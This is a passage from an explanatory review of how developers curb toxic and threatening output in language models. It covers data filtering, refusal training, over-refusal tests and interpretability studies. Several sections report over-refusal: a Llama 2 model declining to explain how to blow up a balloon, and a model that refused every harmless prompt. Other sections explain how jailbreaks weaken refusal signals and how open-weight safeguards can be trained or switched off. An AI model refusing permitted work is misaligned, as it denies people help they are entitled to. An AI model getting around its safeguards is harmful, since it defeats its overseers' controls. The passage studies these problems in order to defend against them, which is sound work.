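Filtering can change whose writing remains in the training data, as well as who appears in it. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective gave somewhat higher toxicity scores to text that resembled African American English. The correlation was weak (0.16 for the openings), but even a weak bias removes a lot of writing across billions of documents.

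### Mixing 4chan into a clean collection

Longpre and colleagues measured their models' toxicity before trying to suppress it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the developer then suppresses it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each mixture twice to reduce the effect of chance.

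Without any intervention, models became more toxic as the share of 4chan in their training data rose, at least up to 20%. The researchers then tried to reduce toxicity with an instruction to be respectful, three strengths of activation steering, and direct preference optimization, a form of fine-tuning that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about minority groups. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction error means the model is worse at predicting ordinary web text.

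| Remedy | ToxiGen: clean → 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean → 10% 4chan | Prediction error: clean → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
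| Preference training | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

With every remedy, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few examples of toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it disturbs them too, and that more examples make the representation more distinct and easier to suppress. Their finding that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan supports this.

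The benefit is less clear than the rows suggest, because steering at the same strength damaged the 4chan model more. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model (an error of 2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88), which did roughly equal damage. The 4chan model still scores far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The result for preference training is stronger evidence, since the training more than halved the score on RealToxicityPrompts with almost no extra damage.

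Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with automatically generated jailbreaks. Out of 200 harmful requests, the attacks succeeded on 46% with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. They don't recommend 10% 4chan data for every model, because they expect the best amount to vary. In their experiments, the benefit from steering began to shrink above that share.

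### Rewriting and labelling instead of deleting

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, wanted models to learn about harmful subjects without learning to imitate harmful text. They processed a large web collection in five steps:

1. Two classifiers gave each document a harm score from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score.
2. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 as educational text. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
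3. A model turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful, such as help with harassment, and the other politely declines and explains why.
4. A model rewrote those dialogues as articles about the ethics involved.
5. The researchers inserted a special warning marker at random points in harmful documents. When the trained model writes, a program can check which possible next words are likely to lead to the marker and discard them.

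Researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and then gave them all refusal training. Afterwards, nearly every model refused nearly every harmful test request, so the differences in pretraining seemed not to matter. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again.

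The model trained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten documents lowered the rate to 33.6%, then adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the ethics articles lowered it to 20.0%. Adding the warning markers as well lowered it to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the markers only during fine-tuning, so introducing them earlier made a difference.

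Maini and colleagues think that a model trained only on safe text never learns how to respond to unsafe requests. That is plausible, but a model trained only on the safest documents also learns from a narrower range of text, and a five-point gap might not reappear if the training were repeated. Most of the improvement came from adding text in which people discuss harm or refuse to help with it. Except where the researchers used markers, these results support teaching a model about abuse more than training it on raw abuse.

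Researchers have since tried variations on this approach. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when safety data enters training, and also tests models after fine-tuning on mathematics. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI affects a model's behaviour, adds synthetic text without necessarily filtering the rest, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

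### Should a model ever see abusive text?

The argument for removing abuse from training data is that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to take out later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* calls filtering "a safer option" because the safeguards added afterwards are still weak. The strongest evidence concerns biological threats rather than abuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered out information about biological threats. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on that information.

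Threats are harder to filter out than knowledge about dangerous pathogens, which is specialized and appears in relatively few documents. Writing a threat requires knowledge of what frightens people and of how to write "I will", and a model can learn both from crime reports and ordinary letters. Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models trained on no unsafe pictures still produced some, apparently by combining harmless elements. Filtering can make threatening language less likely, as Longpre and colleagues' results suggest, but it probably cannot remove a model's ability to write threats.

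A model trained without abusive text may not recognize abuse. A chatbot needs to recognize threats to refuse to write them, and to help someone who asks whether a message from a former partner is dangerous. But filtering reduced recognition by less than 2% except at the strictest threshold. A developer can also train a separate moderation classifier on abusive text without giving that text to the chatbot.

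The benefit that Li and colleagues found from steering lasts only while the steering is on. A company that runs its own chatbot can keep it on, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch it off, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had left 4chan out of the training data. Developers of open-weight models therefore have a stronger reason to filter heavily. A company that hosts its own model can keep more of the material with less risk, though rewriting or labelling it looks better than using it raw.

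### Toxic text and threatening text are different things

All of these experiments measured general toxicity or compliance with many kinds of harmful request, and neither is a good substitute for measuring threats. In an appendix, Gehman and colleagues report scores for Perspective's separate threat label, which covers descriptions of an intention to injure someone. In an open copy of GPT-2's training data, 5.5% of documents scored at least 0.5 for threat, but only 2.1% did for toxicity. Even if every toxic document were also threatening, a toxicity filter set at 0.5 would miss more than 60% of the documents with a high threat score.

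Many of those documents are probably harmless, because the collection is largely news and a report of a murder trial can describe an intention to kill. Toxicity classifiers also rely heavily on insults and swear words, so they can miss a polite threat such as "I know which school your daughter goes to." A model that learned to threaten people politely could therefore appear to have improved when measured by these classifiers.

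Another reason for caution is that the models researchers trained from scratch on text with varying amounts of toxicity were small. They had between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Li and colleagues' models scored about 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. A larger model might need fewer examples to learn how threats work, which would make filtering less effective, or it might recognize abuse well from descriptions alone, in which case filtering would do less harm to that ability. To find out, researchers would have to filter documents by threat score, train large models on the filtered and unfiltered data, give them the same refusal training and ask each for threatening letters.

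## Experiments in training models to refuse

The launch version of GPT-4 declined the request for a threatening letter because OpenAI had trained it to. Refusal training makes refusal the more likely reply from a model that can already write such a letter, either by giving the model refusals to imitate or by rewarding it for refusing. This works well on plainly harmful requests, but it is harder to train a model to refuse a stalker and still help a novelist, a content moderator or someone who has received a threatening letter.

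### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate demonstrations in which human trainers showed how it should respond to a prompt. If the prompt asked for a threatening letter, the demonstration would be a refusal. But one good example doesn't show which of the model's other likely replies are bad. OpenAI therefore added RLHF, which trains a second model, the reward model, on people's rankings of replies.

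A reward model gives each reply a score, r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out a popular formula, in which the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a threatening letter scores 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.6, the formula gives an 80% chance that a person would prefer the letter.

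Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike the text it learned from. Training therefore tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how much that movement costs. This problem has a known solution:

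new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The multiplier can be tiny but never zero, so any reply that the starting model could write keeps some probability, however heavily training penalizes it. Real training only approximates this solution, but the result helps explain why training makes refusal more likely without guaranteeing it.

OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. This made its models much safer, but where the instructions had been too vague, the models still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocent questions. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early GPT-4 replied that it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products.

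### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

When a user asks for a threatening letter, a more frightening one fulfils the request better but does more harm to the person who receives it. A reward model trained only to favour helpful replies will tend to favour the letter.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this conflict at Anthropic. They collected two sets of human judgments. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they tended to prefer the wrong reply.

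Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusals of harmful requests. Larger reward models did better on both kinds of data at once and depended less on the exact mixture. The conflict between the two goals therefore arises partly because cruder reward models have to favour compliance or refusal in general, without learning when each is appropriate as better models can.

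However, because crowdworkers kept choosing the worse reply, the conversations in the harmlessness data explored bad behaviour thoroughly but contained few examples of a very good response to a harmful request. The researchers thought this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

### GPT-4's written rubric

OpenAI's remedy for vague instructions was a rule-based reward model. This was GPT-4 itself, used as a classifier. It read a reply, usually together with the prompt, and graded it against a rubric that people had written. A simple rubric has four grades:

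- a refusal in the desired style
- an evasive or rambling refusal
- a reply containing disallowed content
- a safe reply that does not refuse

OpenAI could reward the model for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering prompts known to be safe. It added this signal to the ordinary reward during reinforcement learning.

The table below shows a worked example with invented numbers. It uses the weighted sum that *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) later gave for a more developed version of the method. The classifier estimates the probability that a reply refuses, the probability that it lectures the user and the probability that it contains disallowed content. The rule reward is 1.5 times the first probability, minus the second, minus 2.5 times the third.

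| Reply to a request for a threatening letter | Preference reward | Refuses | Lectures | Disallowed | Rule reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | −2.40 | −0.40 |
| A short, polite refusal | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | +1.45 | 2.05 |
| A refusal that scolds the user | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0 | +0.50 | 0.80 |

With the preference reward alone, the letter scores highest. Adding the rule reward makes the polite refusal score highest and the letter lowest. Suppose the starting model is nine times as likely to write the letter as the polite refusal, and ignore the third reply. With β at 0.5 and only the preference reward, the solution above gives about 148 letters for every polite refusal. With both rewards, it gives one letter for every 15 polite refusals, and halving β changes this to one letter for about every 2,000.

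The ranking of responses depends on the weights. If the penalty for disallowed content were 1 instead of 2.5, the letter would score 1.04 and beat the scolding refusal. OpenAI calculated weights that would overcome unwanted preferences in its reward model, and rewrote some of the ranking data that conflicted with the rules. It also added synthetic refusals to the demonstrations, so that the model would produce enough good refusals for reinforcement learning to reward. Finally, it collected rankings from people trying to get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI says this last step made GPT-4 more robust but did not fully solve jailbreaks.

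OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy 29% more often when handling sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm or medicine. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These results are now historical. The two models differed in much more than their safety training, so we can't tell from them how much the rubric contributed. The 82% fall in compliance is also relative, so if GPT-3.5 had complied with 40 of 100 requests, GPT-4 would still have complied with about seven.

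### Written rules against human labels

Mu and colleagues, also at OpenAI, ran the more controlled test. They trained three models of the same size on different feedback and compared the results. The largest versions were comparable in size to GPT-4. The first model learned only from judgments of helpfulness. The second also learned from safety judgments by experienced annotators. The third learned from the helpfulness judgments plus rule-based rewards.

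The researchers built the rules by dividing their policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticizes the user's values". A language model is more accurate when it judges one statement at a time than when it applies a long policy all at once. The largest grader model judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%. The researchers then fitted the rules' weights so that each better reply scored at least one point higher than each worse one, as far as possible. They hand-labelled only 518 replies, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

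The table gives the results for the largest models. WildChat is a collection of real chatbot conversations, from which the researchers took 790 prompts that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe.

| Training | Replies to flagged WildChat prompts without disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered, as judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.3% | 98.1% |
| Plus human safety labels | 99.8% | 84.7% |
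| Plus rule-based rewards | 96.0% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues favour the rules because they gave the best balance between safety and usefulness, but their summary measure weights the two equally. On the WildChat prompts, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content about 4% of the time, against 0.2% for the one trained on human labels. With two other automatic graders, the ratio was about four to one. A company mainly worried about its chatbot threatening people could reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels, despite all the harmless requests it refuses.

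An earlier model, the first trained on human labels, was even worse. It refused every harmless prompt in the test, and its refusals also gave it a perfect safety score. The researchers traced this to the annotators' rankings, which included many refusals ranked as the best reply to a harmful prompt but too few ranked as a bad reply to a harmless one. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to teach the model to refuse everything. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals as low-ranked replies to harmless prompts.

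The experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with no separate category for threats or harassment.

### Training on pairs with DPO

Reinforcement learning is complicated and can be unstable. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids it by training the language model straight from pairs of replies. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution given earlier so that a reply's reward depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it. One awkward term remains, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt and cancels out when two replies are compared. This leaves a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

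L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a fixed copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

For a request for a threatening letter, y_w could be a refusal and y_l the letter. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the refusal four times as likely as before and the letter a tenth as likely, then with β at 0.5 the expression inside σ is 0.5 × (log 4 − log 0.1) = 1.84, and the loss falls to 0.15. The pair now has less influence on further training, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the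 model could degenerate.

In this formula, the loss depends only on how much the refusal has gained relative to the letter, here by a factor of 40, so DPO does not guarantee that the refusal becomes more likely. The loss would be the same if the refusal had become half as likely and the letter 80 times less likely. The lost probability would then have gone to replies outside the pair, which could include a differently worded threat. Developers therefore need many varied pairs and need to test what the model writes.

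Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO) matched or beat reinforcement learning at training models of up to 6 billion parameters to control sentiment, summarize text and respond in single-turn dialogue. Researchers have had to examine models' internal workings to see what the training changes.

### Replacing human judgments with principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model could learn to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

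In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then had it criticize each reply according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, four times. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and its revision advised against this because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

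In the second stage, the new model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. The new models were also almost never evasive. An earlier Anthropic assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Anthropic could use the principles to ask the model to explain its refusals instead.

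But the comparison wasn't quite fair. The researchers told crowdworkers to prefer, when both replies were harmless, the one that explained its objection. The older training data was collected without that instruction, so part of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than any advantage of AI feedback over human feedback.

Models trained with this method for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The critiques were often inaccurate, and in larger models they made little difference to how harmless the rewritten replies were.

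### Reasoning over a policy

In the methods so far, the written rules help to produce labels or rewards, but the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train a model on the text of the rules. It is for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI used it for o1 and later models in that series:

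1. It trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It placed the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and had a model reason about the policy and answer a set of prompts.
3. It removed the policy from the prompts, kept the good answers and fine-tuned the model on them. To reproduce the reasoning, the model now had to recall the policy from training.
4. It used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that could see the policy, to improve the reasoning further.

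Training a model to recall a policy should work well for requests involving threats, where the right answer often depends on several conditions. For example, a policy might allow a threat in a novel but forbid one addressed to a real person. A model that can recall this policy can check whether the recipient is real before it answers.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, whereas many earlier changes had improved one at the expense of the other. But o1 was also more capable and had time to reason, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

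OpenAI did not release its policies or training data, so outside researchers wrote their own. *STAR-1* (2025), for example, describes policies for eight categories of harm. Safety training has had mixed results in reasoning models, which don't reliably refuse the right requests just because they reason before answering. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier methods, R2D and SafeChain. R2D made models refuse most harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones.

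### Grading the reply instead of the request

All of this training still encourages a model to sort requests into two groups, those to fulfil and those to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. They had noticed that o3 would refuse a question about igniting fireworks material but answer a more neutrally worded request for the same information. Their method, safe completions, gives each reply two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and multiplies them:

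reward = h × s

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. The invented scores below rate replies to a man who asks for a letter to frighten his former wife into dropping a court case.

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit threat | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A letter with a veiled threat | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
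| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with an offer to draft a settlement proposal | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

With an added penalty, as in the GPT-4 example, a high enough preference reward could outweigh serious harm. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a seriously harmful reply scores low however helpful it is. But the veiled threat still scores higher than the bare refusal, so the method depends on the model finding the fourth reply.

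Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, covering illegal activity, erotic content, hate and private information. The new method improved safety on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. Among the malicious requests, it did slightly worse on those about illegal activity. When it failed, however, the harm was usually less severe.

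Human reviewers reached a similar verdict on 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour, judging 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The automatic helpfulness ratings are less informative for malicious requests. Their scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and any safety advice a higher one, so a model that explains its refusals is bound to score better.

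The benefit of giving a partial answer instead of refusing is probably smaller for threats than for chemistry or computer security. A model can explain in general terms how fireworks ignite and leave out the dangerous details, but there is no equivalent summary of a threat. The model can still help with the problem behind the request, such as an unpaid debt or a custody dispute. When a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, OpenAI's policy on illegal activity still calls for a polite refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

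### What laboratories say they do in 2026

OpenAI organizes this work around its Model Spec, the company's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Under the version OpenAI (2025) published in October, the model should follow instructions except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe completion. OpenAI used safe completions in the models it released, according to its GPT-5 system card.

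Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in January, and anyone may reuse it. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reported that the company uses the document directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank replies. Azar described a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

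Academic work has moved in a similar direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replies that explain a refusal and suggest a safer alternative. In Mu and colleagues' experiments two years earlier, the ideal response to most harmful requests was a brief apology and a statement that the model could not help.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a player who asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a programmer's question about how to kill, or stop, a Python process. The same paper explains that strengthening safety training to catch more harmful prompts can also make a model refuse a disproportionate number of harmless ones that resemble them.

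The best-known test of whether models refuse safe requests is *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words. Several leading models of the time refused many of them, apparently because they were too sensitive to particular words. One version of Llama 2 declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". Changing the system prompt helped, but not consistently. Later tests include OR-Bench and OKTest. To score a model, researchers search its replies for typical refusal phrases or use another language model to judge whether each reply is a refusal.

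A good score on an over-refusal test can be misleading, since a model that does anything it is told will never over-refuse. Mu and colleagues' helpfulness-only model answered 100% of the XSTest prompts they used, but it also produced disallowed content for about 31% of the flagged WildChat prompts. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, across several tests and families of models.

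XSTest may also be too easy. Mu and colleagues' model trained on human labels answered 95.5% of its prompts, but only 84.7% of the harmless prompts in the human evaluation. That evaluation combined 198 XSTest prompts with roughly 85 harmless ones from WildChat that a filter had wrongly flagged. If the model refused XSTest prompts at the same rate in both tests, it must have refused about 40% of the WildChat ones. For the model trained with rules, the same calculation gives about 9%. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that real requests on sensitive subjects are much harder to judge than XSTest prompts.

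OpenAI's main remedy for needless refusals in GPT-4 was to train on prompts near the boundary between allowed and disallowed requests. Its models rewrote harmful prompts into "boundary prompts", which were as similar as possible to the originals but did not ask for anything disallowed. OpenAI then used the rule-based reward to check that GPT-4 was not refusing them. A model that relies on alarming words to decide what to refuse will fail on these pairs, because both prompts contain those words.

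The invented requests below could serve as boundary prompts for a threatening letter.

| Person | Harmless request | What an unnecessary refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist | Write the note that the stalker leaves in chapter three | Time, or a less convincing villain |
| A woman who has received a threat | Is this message serious, and how do I report it? | Advice when she may be in danger |
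| A content moderator | Label each of these 200 messages as a threat or not | Slower removal of real threats |
| A court interpreter | Translate this voicemail exactly | An incomplete record of the evidence |

The novelist's request is the hardest case for a developer, because a good answer contains the same kind of text that a stalker wants. In the other three rows, somebody else has already written the threat and the model only has to explain, label or translate it, so a refusal protects nobody. Mu and colleagues included classifying, translating and summarizing harmful material among the requests that their models should fulfil, along with fiction about self-harm. But they report only one overall score for harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether their models refuse novelists more often than moderators.

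When Mu and colleagues raised the share of harmful prompts in the training data, the model became safer but also refused more harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes an extra stage before safety training, in which the model learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. *Please refuse to answer me!* instead changes how the model chooses each word when a refusal seems likely to be a mistake.

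One of Mu and colleagues' models refused everything because of unbalanced rankings, but researchers understand over-refusal in general less well. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026), models may still reject harmless requests after training on correct labels, and existing remedies give little insight into why.

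## What happens inside the model

A model that refuses to write a threatening letter may still be able to write one. Most research on the inner workings of models suggests that safety training leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to use it. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning on material with no abuse in it can make a model hostile, occasionally to the point of threatening its user.

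### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token. Each list defines a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. If toxic texts tend to lie on one side of that space and non-toxic texts on the other, the direction from the non-toxic group to the toxic group represents toxicity.

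A linear probe is a simple way to find such a direction. Researchers take thousands of texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, run them through the model, record the activations and fit one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is toxic. The list of weights is a direction, and the further a text's activations lie along it, the higher the probability.

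An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but the model may not use this information when it writes. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-2 Medium using about 560,000 labelled internet comments. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and they then used it to search the model for the parts that produce toxic words.

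Each layer of GPT-2 Medium contains 4,096 units called neurons. A neuron has two lists of parameters, a key and a value. The model compares the current activations, x, with the key, k. If they match well, it adds the value, v, to the activations:

x ← x + m × v, where m depends on k · x

The term k · x is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and m is close to zero when that sum is zero or negative. Every value makes some next words more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 values closest in direction to the probe and looked at which words each one made more likely. One made swear words more likely, another insults such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third sexual terms.

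To test whether these toxic vectors affected the model's output, the researchers had it continue 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text. Subtracting a single toxic vector from the activations during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

DPO training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences then reduced the model's toxicity score to 0.208. The training barely changed the toxic vectors or any other parameter, but the model now activated those vectors less strongly. Tiny adjustments in many earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, so that they no longer matched the toxic neurons' keys.

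Suppose, for simplicity, that keys and activations each have two numbers instead of 1,024. If a toxic neuron's key is (1, 2) and the activations reaching it are (2, 1), the match is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so the neuron adds its toxic value. If training then shifts the activations by (−1, −1.5), to (1, −0.5), the match becomes 1×1 + 2×(−0.5) = 0 and the neuron adds nothing, although its own weights have not changed.

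Lee and colleagues confirmed this account by reversing the effect. Without retraining the model, they made a small edit that made a few toxic neurons easier to activate, and the score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value. They suspect that the changes were so small because DPO, like RLHF, penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, which preserves its general abilities but seems to preserve unwanted ones too.

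### More than a few toxic neurons

The conclusion that DPO leaves the ability in place has held up better than the explanation of how it does so. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, the researchers set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO levels and changed nothing else. If lower activations in these neurons explained the effect of DPO, this change should have reduced toxicity almost as much as the training did.

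| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest was the net effect of small shifts across all the neurons, slightly more than half of which came to contribute less to toxicity while the others contributed more. In many of the helpful shifts, neurons that push the model away from toxic language became more active.

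The last column shows what happened when Yang and colleagues changed four groups of neurons that together include every neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen. This reproduced all of the effect of DPO in two models and most of it in the other two. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because it leaves out the neurons whose contribution had risen. But it shows that the effect is spread across many neurons, which makes it hard to find a small part of a model to delete so that it can no longer write abuse.

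In all four models, the neurons' value vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction after DPO as before. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This fits a simple picture of refusal, in which training makes an apology more likely than "Dear" as the opening but doesn't change how likely the rest of the letter is to follow "Dear".

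Both studies measured toxicity in text continuations and did not test refusals or threats. A threat can be written without swear words or insults, so the ability to write one is probably even harder to isolate than toxicity.

### Recognizing harm and refusing are separate

A model might refuse to write a threatening letter because it represents the request as harmful, or only because the request resembles others that it learned to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and at different points in the prompt.

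Researchers recorded models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, including some that the models had handled wrongly. They took the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the activations for a harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests, even if the model went on to fulfil it. At the end of the prompt, the activations for a harmful request that the model fulfilled resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

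To rule out the possibility that the model had misjudged the requests it handled wrongly, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly". It generally stayed "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction, even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

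These results suggest why models refuse some harmless requests. A model could represent a novelist's request for a villain's note as harmless and still refuse it. The results also suggest why some jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues found that some of them weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harm. Anyone with an open-weight model can train away its refusals, and this result implies that the altered model would still represent a request for a threatening letter as harmful while complying with it.

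The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build Latent Guard, which classifies prompts from a model's activations, regardless of whether the model refuses. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, Latent Guard classified 75% of prompts correctly using Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation classifier. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two classifiers' overall accuracy was closer.

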